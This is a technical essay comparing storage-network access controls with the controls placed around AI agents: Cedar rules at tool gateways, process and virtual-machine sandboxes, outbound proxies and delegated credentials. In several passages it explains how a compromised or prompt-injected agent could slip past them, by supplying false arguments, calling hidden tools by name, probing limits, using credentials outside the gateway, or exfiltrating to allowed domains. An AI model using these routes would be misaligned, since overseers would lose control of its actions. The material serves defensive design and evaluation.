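Storage companies now present these controls as a defense against AI agents too. In *Trust, but verify*, Dunbar, who leads marketing for NetApp's security products, writes that storage is one of the few places where governance controls "remain enforceable" if an agent becomes compromised. The article offers no tests of this claim, but readers can check it against how the controls work.

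The claim holds for units outside the mask and for locked copies, under the conditions already described. An agent that takes over Host A can do no more to them than a human attacker with full control of the host. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model chose the commands, provided the array, its management systems and its means of identifying servers are sound.

NetApp also offers multi-admin verification, which requires independent approval before a sensitive operation such as deleting a volume or destroying snapshots. An agent with an administrator's login therefore can't complete such an operation alone. This protection depends on the agent having no access to the approvers' accounts and on the approvers recognizing a bad request.

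Dunbar goes further, saying that an agent should never be able to delete, encrypt, modify or exfiltrate data without independent verification. Requiring approval for administrative operations can't achieve that. A request to delete a database's volume would need a second person's approval, but an agent that maintains the database could destroy the same contents by overwriting them with ordinary writes. The agent causes writes all day, and no one could review each of them. NetApp's monitoring might alert an administrator to signs such as mass file operations, but some of the damage may already be done by then.

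Dunbar also recommends a distinct identity for every agent. In a SAN, though, the mask applies to the initiator, so the array gives two agents on Host A access to the same units. An administrator could run each agent in its own virtual machine with its own NPIV port, but the hypervisor would then have to keep the two identities separate.

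## Gateways that check an agent's tool calls

A gateway for tool calls can use more information than a storage array, which identifies only the initiator. Each call includes the name of an operation, its arguments and usually a token that identifies the caller. One rule can therefore let a refund agent issue small refunds and refuse the same request from a reporting agent on the same machine.

### From the model's output to the tool

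AWS sells a gateway of this kind, AgentCore Gateway, and a companion service for writing its rules, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rule service left its trial phase on 3 March 2026, in thirteen of the company's regions. A refund passes through the system like this:

1. The model returns text that contains a tool call: the operation `process_refund`, order number 12345, amount 450.
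2. The harness reads the call and writes it as a message in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools. It attaches the caller's token and sends both to the gateway.
3. The gateway combines the message and the token into an authorization request with four parts: a principal (who is asking), an action (the tool), a resource (the gateway itself) and a context (the arguments).
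4. A policy engine, which stores the rules, compares the request with them and returns "allow" or "deny".
5. If the answer is "allow", the gateway calls the tool and sends back the result. If it is "deny", the gateway never contacts the tool, and the harness receives an error message that the model reads on its next turn.

The gateway's decision doesn't depend on how the tool call came about, which helps when the harness itself is faulty. For example, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw, one of the dispatch flaws called CoreBreak, that let a logged-in user run a harness's tools without going through the model.

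Checking tool calls at a gateway adds a delay. Uppala (2026) built a similar gateway for *Prompts Don't Protect* and measured a median response time of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with half a second to 30 seconds for a typical model response. The test covered only requests for the list of tools, on one machine with no real network, so a busy gateway would be slower, but users are still unlikely to notice the delay. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, a guide to building a gateway from open-source parts, sets a limit of 100 milliseconds per decision because development teams will start calling the underlying services directly if checks are slow.

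### A refund rule and three calls

AgentCore's rules use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access decisions. The refund rule from Brooker's essay, with some names shortened, looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
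  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

Cedar also has forbid rules, which have the same form as permit rules. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. An engine with no rules therefore denies every call, like a storage network with the "No Access" default that Broadcom recommends. The order of the rules doesn't matter. If an administrator forbids all refunds above $1,000, no permit rule can override the ban.

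The table follows three calls through the refund rule, assuming that the engine holds no others.

| Input to the decision | Who supplies it | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | Signed token | refund-agent | refund-agent | report-agent |
| Tool | Model | process_refund | process_refund | process_refund |
| Amount | Model | $450 | $600 | $450 |
| Gateway | The gateway's own configuration | refund-gateway | refund-gateway | refund-gateway |
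| **Decision** | | **Allow** | **Deny** | **Deny** |

Default deny blocks both calls without a forbid rule, because the $600 call fails the condition on the amount and the reporting agent's call fails the condition on the username. The model's output may be identical in the first and third calls, with only the token differing. The model can't change the token by writing different output, because an identity service signed it and any alteration would invalidate the signature. The sample token in AWS's *Policy Overview* also includes the role "admin", which has no effect here because no rule refers to it.

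### Facts that the model writes

The username is as reliable as the service that issued the token. The amount comes from the agent and has no such backing, but in this case that is safe because the tool pays out the same figure that the rule checked. A compromised agent that writes 450 to get past the limit gets a refund of only $450.

Other arguments are less safe. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a sample rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and takes that date from the call's arguments. If the tool doesn't look up the real date, a compromised agent can enter last week's date for a two-year-old order, and the forbid rule won't match. Another rule in the article excludes limited-edition products from a discount, but relies on the model to list the product types correctly. The article does distinguish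 inputs that come from the token, such as a customer's tier, from inputs that come from the model, such as order quantities. But its remedy is to restrict the model's arguments to permitted values, which doesn't help if a permitted value is false.

A rule in AgentCore can't look up the order either. AWS's *Schema constraints* says rules can read essentially only the caller's identity and the tool's arguments (other AWS documentation adds the current time). Cedar also evaluates each call separately, so a rule can't count earlier refunds. AWS has since added rules that can take earlier calls into account, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that these lack Cedar's formal analysis.

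### Hidden tools and refused calls

Before calling any tools, a harness normally requests a list of them from the gateway, much as a server queries the switches' directory for storage ports. AgentCore Gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. To find these tools, it evaluates the rules with the principal filled in and the arguments left unknown. The refund agent's list therefore includes `process_refund`, though the gateway may still refuse a $600 refund, while the reporting agent's list doesn't include the tool.

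Filtering doesn't reliably stop an agent from trying to call a hidden tool, because a model can get the tool's name from planted text or public documentation, or by guessing. AWS says that filtering removes a whole class of risk because an agent "can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists". Soft zoning relies on the same assumption, which is false there too.

Hiding a tool from an agent's list does not by itself stop the agent from calling it. The program mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. It had settings to restrict agents to read-only or non-destructive tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), versions before 3.6.0 applied these settings to the list of tools but not to the calls, so any client could still run a restricted tool by using its name. GitLab calls the control "effectively cosmetic"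 and rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

Refusing a disallowed call is like hard zoning, in which the switch drops the frame. The refusal works even if the agent has the name of a tool left off its filtered list, so it enforces permissions in a way that filtering the list does not. AgentCore Gateway and Uppala's gateway both filter the list and refuse disallowed calls. Uppala's gateway checks each call again in case the model has invented a tool name or copied one from an injected instruction.

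Filtering still affects how an agent behaves. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was one that the agent wasn't allowed to use. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent refund. Three models each tried all the tasks:

| Model | Forbidden choices, no guidance | Forbidden choices, permitted tools listed in the prompt |
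|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% |

With a filtered list the rate had to be zero for all three, because the models had no forbidden tools left to choose. The other rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate test, the models were free to decline 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, and Haiku made no call in 99% of cases with only the prompt to guide it. These models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The experiment supports the narrower claim that obedience to a written list varies a lot between models, in ways an operator can't easily predict.

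When AgentCore Gateway refuses a call, it tells the agent that no policy applies to the request, whereas a server outside a zone gets no explanation when its frames are dropped. A well-behaved agent can respond by trying something else. A compromised agent can use the message to search for the limit by asking for $600, then $550, then $499, though the rule still works if the agent learns the limit.

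Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources, which are documents or data for an agent to read, and prompts, which are ready-made instructions. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the gateway allows requests for both regardless of the rules, so if a company publishes its customer records as an MCP resource, no Cedar rule on the gateway protects them.

### Analysing the rules before use

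An administrator can check the mask for two hosts and three logical units by reading a six-cell table. Rules about amounts, tiers and product types cover far too many possible requests to check this way. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule language that leaves out features such as general loops so that a compiler can translate any set of rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, can then answer questions about every possible request at once.

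For example, to compare an old set of rules with a new one, the solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies, and shows the administrator any it finds. If it proves that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent, which no finite number of tests could establish. Cutler and colleagues found that translating and answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average in the applications they tried.

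AWS runs checks like these when someone writes a rule or attaches it to a gateway. Its article works through several mistakes:

- A permit rule requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never match. The author meant "or".
- A permit rule applies if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100, so it always matches.
- An author narrows an exception. The old rule gave no bulk discount on limited-edition products, and the new one refuses it only for orders above 200 units. The longer condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

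Cedar's validator first runs a simpler check, comparing each rule with a schema that lists the tools and the types of their arguments. It rejects any rule that refers to something not in the schema. This matters most for forbid rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision, so a broken forbid rule no longer restricts anything. Ignoring a broken permit rule can only lead to a refusal. For example, if a forbid rule reads the caller's region from the token, a caller whose token has no region would escape the ban. The validator prevents this by requiring rules to check that an optional value is present before reading it.

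These checks cannot establish that a rule is the one its owner wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that should allow refunds of "$500 or less", but writes it with `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid, allows some requests and denies others, and contradicts nothing else, so the solver reports no problem. It could find the discrepancy only if someone also wrote the requirement as a formula, and that person could make the same mistake.

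InfoQ's gateway guide contains a larger mismatch. The text says that agents may change infrastructure on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the rule uses New York time. It would therefore block a change at 10:00 UTC, which the text allows, and permit one at 20:00 UTC, which the text forbids. That rule is written in a different language, Rego, but no analysis of a rule alone could determine which time zone the author meant.

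In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur when a language model writes the rules. They used 200 sets of requirements, each with a reference set of Cedar rules. When the model wrote Cedar directly from the prose, its rules were equivalent to the reference in 132 cases. Their system first breaks the requirements into small statements, which a reviewer (a person or another model) must approve. The model then writes rules, and the solver checks them against the approved statements. With this system, the rules were equivalent to the reference in 178 cases. In the other 22, they passed the checks but still differed from the reference.

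In one of their examples, a musician wants her band to be able to download her new album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", a rule based on it lets members of any band download the album. Every later check misses the mistake because it uses the same schema, which can't distinguish members of her band from members of other bands. AWS offers its own service for turning English into Cedar, with solver checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The rules about the $500 limit, the time zone and the band would all pass those checks.

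### What the authorization theorem guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, put the guarantee of such a gate in mathematical form. They start with a finite set *A* of action types, such as reading a document or sending an email. The model can only propose an action from this set, with parameters. A function σ takes the action, its parameters and a context, which includes the caller's identity, and returns "allow" or "deny". If it returns "allow", a separate trusted program turns the proposal into a real tool call. Their theorem states that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause either of the following:

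- the execution of an action outside *A*;
- the execution of an action *a* with parameters *p* in context *c* where σ(*a*, *p*, *c*) = deny.

"Correctly implemented" covers three assumptions: the function is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer; it contains no language model; and every action passes through it, which is Anderson's requirement of a check on every access. If these hold, the conclusion follows almost by definition, since nothing runs without σ's approval, so the difficulty is all in making the assumptions true.

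A plain Cedar rule meets the first two. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how AWS has since added support for rules that use a content filter's score, such as an estimate of whether a text contains a prompt attack. An attacker may be able to fool the filter. This does limited harm in a forbid rule, which can only take permissions away, because the other rules still apply. A permit rule that relies on the score is riskier, because fooling the filter then gains the attacker access.

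The third assumption is harder to meet, because agents often have routes around the gateway. In a storage network, a server's cable leads to a switch and its frames have no other way out. AWS promises enforcement only for traffic that passes through the gateway. If an agent can run commands, reach the internet and read a password for the payment service, it can issue a refund without calling the gateway. Network limits can force the agent's traffic through the gateway. In InfoQ's design, the agent instead holds no credentials for the infrastructure, so it could not log in even if it reached the infrastructure directly. Only a short-lived process behind the gateway can make changes.

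Even when all three assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out the refund with the false order date. Bhattarai and Vu write that persuasive text cannot influence σ. Such text can't change the function, but the model chooses some of the function's inputs. Given a false date, σ returns "allow", and the theorem covers only actions for which σ returns "deny". Bhattarai and Vu also state that they claim authorization security and not overall safety, so a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful.

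### Checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a setting where a gate made an agent more useful, even though every refusal interrupts the agent's work. The setting is the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. With gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

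Reddy and colleagues added four checks, each a short program that examines a proposed change and the current database before the tool runs:

- Is the reservation eligible for cancellation, given its fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken?
- Does a baggage change match the customer's allowance?
- Does the call try to change the number of passengers, which the policy never permits?
- Has the agent read the record that it wants to change?

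If a check fails, the agent gets the reason and can try again. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second round with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks solved on all five attempts rose even more, from 8% to 26%. The newer gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but no second round confirmed that gain.

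The likely reason is that a wrong cancellation ruins the task, whereas a blocked one leaves the reservation intact and gives the agent another chance. The gains came mostly from the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the rise on the other 24 was small enough to be chance. The clearest case is a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Configurations with the checks solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, and those without them at most once in 16. The check reads the booking from the database, so it doesn't matter what the customer told the agent. A refund gateway would need the same kind of access to catch a false order date.

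The quality of the checks varied widely. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage check was deterministic, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were required by the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues credit almost the whole gain to the cancellation check, but removing it from a set of five lowered the score by only about two points, so that conclusion is less secure than the overall result.

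Refusals didn't always help, either. In one task the agent kept failing the same check and never found a permitted solution. The test also covers only one domain, and its checks were written from the same policy that the tasks were designed to exercise. Reddy and colleagues didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. In a retail version of the test, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes, adding checks didn't improve the results.

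### When the gateway itself fails

If one of Reddy's checks crashes, the call goes ahead. Failing open like this is reasonable in an experiment about task success, but in production an attacker who could crash the check would get past it. AgentCore Gateway fails closed in at least one situation. AWS warns that if the gateway's own account lacks permission to consult the policy engine, every tool call is refused, even with permit rules in place.

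If a gateway that fails closed goes down, every agent behind it loses its tools at once. A mistaken rule can affect a similar number of agents, and changes take effect within a few seconds. AWS therefore provides a log-only mode, which records what a new rule would have done to real traffic without enforcing it. An administrator can apply this mode to a single rule or to the whole engine. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* states that an engine in log-only mode denies nothing, even if every rule in it is marked active. Someone who reads only the rules would think they were being enforced. A storage administrator could make a similar mistake about a Brocade zone that has fallen back to checking only logins.

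A working gateway can also approve one request but send a different one. Many gateways translate an agent's call into a web request for an older service, placing the arguments in the address or the headers. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research on four of them, Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla, in which tool arguments could alter other parts of the outgoing request. For example, an order number containing a question mark might add a parameter that the gateway had not checked against its rules. The sample code in InfoQ's guide has a similar weakness, noted in its text. The gateway checks the hash of an infrastructure plan before approving it, but nothing in the code ensures that the plan with that hash is the one that runs.

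## Sandboxes and network limits around the agent

Coding agents usually have a tool that runs shell commands, and a single call to it can start actions that never pass through a gateway. Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests. The tool call contains little more than the command `npm test`, but the program it starts may read hundreds of files, launch other programs and open network connections. If an attacker has planted code in a package the project uses, that code may run too.

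Checking the text of the command at a gateway gives weak protection. Wang and Zheng (2026), describing their own agent sandbox in *Sandlock*, point out that hostile code can rename or rewrite any program that a rule forbids by name.

Any program has to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file or a connection. A sandbox limits what these requests, called system calls, can do, both for the program and for every program it starts. But the limits apply to files and network addresses, so a sandbox can't distinguish a $450 refund from a $4,500 one, and the gateway is still necessary.

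### From a shared kernel to a separate one

In a process sandbox, the host's kernel restricts chosen programs. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. A container, which packages a program with the files it needs, isolates it by similar means. In each case the program shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let it escape. The documentation of gVisor, a rival design, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise".

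An administrator can reduce this risk by blocking system calls that the program doesn't need, but a coding agent may run almost any development tool and so may need many of them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needed 224 system calls, and puts a trivial program's needs at 15. Most of the kernel therefore remains accessible to the agent, and it is far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor. The advantage of a process sandbox is its low overhead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the overhead of its own sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower.

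gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program on the host. It intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls and handles them with its own code. If the program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry answers from its own table without contacting the host. It does need the host for some operations, but it can make only a limited set of system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* states that the Sentry never passes a program's system call straight through. An attacker would therefore need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

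This protection slows system calls but not ordinary computation. gVisor (2021) reports that at the Chinese financial company Ant, intercepting a call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a native call. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that each new network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer and sequential file reads took 20 to 40% longer. Those delays are small compared with the model's response time of half a second to three seconds. They would probably matter more for an agent that compiles large projects, since gVisor's *Performance Guide* shows high overheads for work with many small file operations. Some software also fails because it uses a feature that the Sentry hasn't implemented.

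A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep that kernel away from the host's memory, and a program called the virtual machine monitor supplies its virtual disk and network card. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside is still confined as long as the hypervisor and the monitor have no exploitable flaws. Both can be large. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, a widely used monitor. Firecracker, their replacement at AWS, has about 50,000 because it leaves out features such as USB devices, but it still relies on the host's kernel for disk access and scheduling.

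Conventional virtual machines often take seconds to start, but Firecracker starts one in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory for each machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that uses this speed to give every agent job its own virtual machine.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What has to be sound | Start-up time in Wang and Zheng's comparison | Other costs |
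|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The kernel | The whole kernel | About 30 ms | Some tools don't work inside it |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a limited set of calls | The Sentry or, if that fails, the kernel | About 200 ms | Slower system calls and file operations; missing kernel features |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware, and kernel services such as disk access | The hypervisor, the monitor and the parts of the host's kernel they use | About 100 ms | Memory for a second kernel |

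The same comparison lists a start-up time of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container. An agent that ran 40 short commands, each in a new container, would spend about 12 seconds on start-up, compared with just over one second with bubblewrap. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of that delay, but the commands can then interfere with each other.

It is clearer which kind of sandbox is weakest than which is strongest. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* reports that programs have escaped from containers through kernel flaws, and that a virtual machine isn't exposed to the same class of flaw. gVisor's developers argue that whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor depends on how much complicated code supports the virtual hardware. They have an interest in the answer, but Anthropic, which uses both, also advises against assuming that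 virtual machines are automatically more secure.

A stronger boundary does not protect the files and services that the agent is allowed to use. A compromised agent with write access to a project folder can delete that folder from inside a virtual machine, just as Host A could encrypt the logical units that its mask allowed it to access.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains why three of the company's products each use a different boundary. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after the session. The code has no access to the user's computer, so the container is there to protect Anthropic's systems and keep users apart.

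Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but asked permission before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The company then added a sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder but have no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

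At that rate, a developer who used to get 100 prompts would get 16. Neither percentage measures security directly. A careful user might also approve 93% of requests if nearly all were harmless, and a fall in prompts doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop. The figures do support the narrower claim that most interruptions were for actions a fixed boundary could permit in advance.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to be able to judge a shell command. Cowork therefore uses a full virtual machine, which contains only the folders that the user or the product has made available. The first version ran the whole agent there, including the harness, so no outside process could let a command escape the limits. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the harness back to the host and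 kept only code execution in the virtual machine.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the agent's code. That seems right for code the agent writes, but a fault in the harness would now occur on the host, outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers out of the virtual machine, and administrators have to decide which of them to trust.

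The virtual machine also caused a problem that Anthropic hadn't planned for. Companies often run security software that watches each computer for suspicious activity, and it couldn't inspect anything inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these are less useful than live monitoring during an attack.

In the containment failures that Anthropic discloses, the established hypervisors and sandboxes did not fail, but the components the company built around them had flaws. Custom components therefore need the most careful review.

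### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

A product can include a sandbox without running the whole agent inside it. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Local MCP servers and the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it. If an administrator blocks sandboxed commands from reading a file, the agent's Read tool may still open it, because that tool follows separate permission rules.

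Two other defaults matter if a company treats the sandbox as an enforcement point:

- If the sandbox can't start, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the decision falls to the user, to another model or to an existing rule, and in one mode the command runs without any check.

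Both defaults suit a developer who wants to get work done, but an administrator can turn them off, so that Claude Code won't start without the sandbox and ignores requests to leave it. To cover the file tools and MCP servers too, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program.

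Many users may have no sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) found that fewer than 40% of surveyed coding-agent users ran their agents in one. The survey had only 68 such users, recruited mainly through Prasakis's own professional and university networks, and Prasakis treats it as anecdotal. The result fits McKerchar's observation in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that most agent products leave sandboxing off by default. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a short comment on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) adds that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

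### How a sandbox controls outbound connections

A sandbox that blocked every connection would be simple, but coding agents need to download packages and read documentation. Claude Code's sandbox allows selected connections through a proxy, a program that makes them on behalf of the sandboxed command. If a command wants to download a package from `registry.npmjs.org`, the process is as follows:

1. The operating system has already removed the direct route out. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no link to the real network. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
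2. The command asks the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`.
3. The proxy compares that name with a list of allowed destinations. The list starts empty. If the name isn't on it, the proxy refuses or waits for a decision from the user or a reviewing model, depending on the settings.
4. The proxy looks up the network address for the name. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine, where other programs may accept commands without a password.
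5. The proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions. The data is normally encrypted, and by default the proxy doesn't decrypt it.

A virtual machine can work the same way. Anthropic's guide for companies that build their own agents describes a Firecracker machine with no external network card. Its only link is a direct channel to the host, where a proxy checks each request. The proxy can also add credentials, which keeps them out of the sandbox.

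The first step makes the list enforceable. Most command-line tools find the proxy through settings that Claude Code gives them, but a program can ignore those settings. If a direct route still existed, the list would depend on the program's cooperation, as soft zoning does. Without that route, a program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything, which is closer to hard zoning. Removing the route also breaks most database drivers inside the sandbox, even if the database's host is on the list, because they don't use the proxy settings.

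### What a destination list shares with zoning

Zoning and a destination list both limit which parties may communicate, but not what they send. With zoning alone, Host A could use every logical unit behind the array port it was allowed to reach. Similarly, an agent allowed to connect to a website can try anything the website offers.

The consequences are usually worse for an agent. The array behind a permitted port normally belongs to the same organization as the server, and only a limited set of initiators can reach it. By contrast, a permitted website may have millions of users, including the attacker. Suppose a company allows `github.com` so that its agent can download code. The site also accepts uploads, so a compromised agent might send it private files that someone outside the company can then read. The proxy would allow the connection because the domain name is approved.

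Anthropic therefore now suggests thinking of each entry on the list as a grant of capability. An administrator who adds a domain permits every function the agent can reach there, including functions nobody intended to allow. Wang and Zheng likewise call limits on addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient".

The list also relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Claude Code's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one. A WWN has a similar weakness, because it is also supplied by the party being restricted.

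A proxy can apply finer rules if it decrypts the traffic. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can let a program fetch pages from one section of a site but block uploads. The program must then accept a certificate from the proxy, which some software won't do without extra configuration. The proxy still can't generally check whether a permitted upload contains the right data. If the agent's job is to publish a report, for example, the proxy may have no way to detect that the report includes someone's salary.

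Shorter lists limit where data can go, but McKerchar notes that they conflict with the reasons for using an agent. An agent doing research can't name every site in advance, and someone has to update the list for each new service. One compromise is to change the agent's access during a task. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards may not, so the sandbox can withdraw access before the tests start. Wang and Zheng also divide tasks into stages with separate limits. One stage can read private data without network access, while another can use the network but gets only the data that the first stage passes on. Whoever writes the task still has to decide which data to pass on.

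Unless an agent's model runs locally, network limits have to let the agent reach the company that provides the model, and the files the agent reads go to that company. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments points out that isolation doesn't change this.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Prasakis distinguishes two boundaries of a sandbox. The boundary with the host protects the user's machine, and the boundary with the network protects the data inside the sandbox and other people's systems. An attacker who can cross one boundary can often use that access to cross the other.

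By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, but can write only to the project folder and a few other places. The network limit is therefore the main safeguard against secrets leaving the machine. If an administrator allowed connections to any destination, a compromised agent could read a private key and send it to an attacker, and the write limits would not stop it.

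If the administrator keeps the short list of destinations but lets commands write anywhere, the agent could alter a file that the user's terminal runs every time it opens. That file would then run outside the sandbox, with the user's full network access. The attacker reaches unit C from Host A in much the same way, through a program on the shared unit B.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain files even within the project folder, including terminal start-up files, scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically, and Claude Code's own settings, which a command could otherwise edit to give itself more access. Anthropic also warns against opening the local channel that carries commands to Docker, because a program that can use it effectively controls the host. The "command devices" on some storage arrays are dangerous for the same reason.

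The sandbox can't protect the project's ordinary code like this, because the agent's job is to edit it. If a developer later runs that code in a normal terminal, any harmful change runs with the developer's permissions. The developer can review the changes first or run the code inside a sandbox too.

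## Credentials and checks at the service that holds the data

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and a sandbox restricts only the programs inside it. But every request for a company's customer records ends at the database that stores them. If the database checks each request itself, the check applies whether the request came through the gateway, from a script that `npm test` started, or from an attacker's laptop.

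### The closest counterpart of masking on the array

Services had such checks long before agents. A database role determines which tables an account may read or change. A row-level rule adds a condition to each query, so a regional support team sees only customers in its region. Cloud permissions can similarly let an account read files in one storage folder but not delete them. These rules are next to the data, like a LUN mask on the array. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, much as Chandramouli and Hibbard advise for masks.

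A service also has information that an array and most gateways lack. The payment service can look up an order's date, price and earlier refunds instead of relying on the date in the agent's call. It can therefore enforce Brooker's stronger rule of one refund per order, up to the original price.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Rittenhouse of AWS and Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. If a person can't get a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person shouldn't be able to get it either. They recommend applying the user's permissions when the query runs, before any results reach the model, because the database can't control what the model writes about a record it has already read. A separate search index of company documents needs the same access rules as the originals,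 just as a snapshot needs its own LUN mask.

### Whose permissions apply

All these checks depend on the identity that the service sees. Red Hat, a software company, built a demonstration with five documents. Bob has access to the Finance and Admin departments' documents, and an agent called summarizer-tech has access to those of Finance and Engineering. Bob asks the agent for help. The agent could use Bob's login, use an account of its own, or get only the access that both of them have:

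| Document | Bob's login | The agent's own account | Only what both may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Roadmap | No | Yes | No |
| Q4 Financial Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies | Yes | No | No |
| HR Guidelines | No | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary (public) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A compromised agent that has Bob's login can do anything Bob can do, and the service logs all of it under Bob's name. Similarly, a storage array can't distinguish between two virtual machines that share one adapter's identifier.

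Giving the agent a separate account fixes the log, but it also lets Bob read the Engineering Roadmap by asking the agent for it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The database returns the salaries because the agent's account has access.

Red Hat recommends the third arrangement, in which the agent's effective permissions are the intersection of two sets:

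{Finance, Admin} ∩ {Finance, Engineering} = {Finance}

If summarizer-tech passes work to another agent, the intersection must also include that agent's permissions. Red Hat's reviewer-ops agent has access to Engineering and Admin but not Finance, the only department left in the intersection, so the chain can read only the public document. Bob could have used reviewer-ops directly and kept his Admin access. A chain of agents can therefore lose permissions that the task needs, which gives administrators a reason to configure agents broadly. Red Hat's reviewer-general agent has access to every department, so the intersection is everything Bob can read, and a compromised agent exposes as much as a compromise of Bob's login would.

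To apply the rule, the service has to know both identities. Red Hat's tokens list the current agent and, nested inside, each delegator before it, back to the user. The agents don't handle these tokens, because an agent that could write its own could list a user with more access. Red Hat's policy engine refuses any request that doesn't trace back to a user, so an agent that runs overnight on a schedule would need another arrangement.

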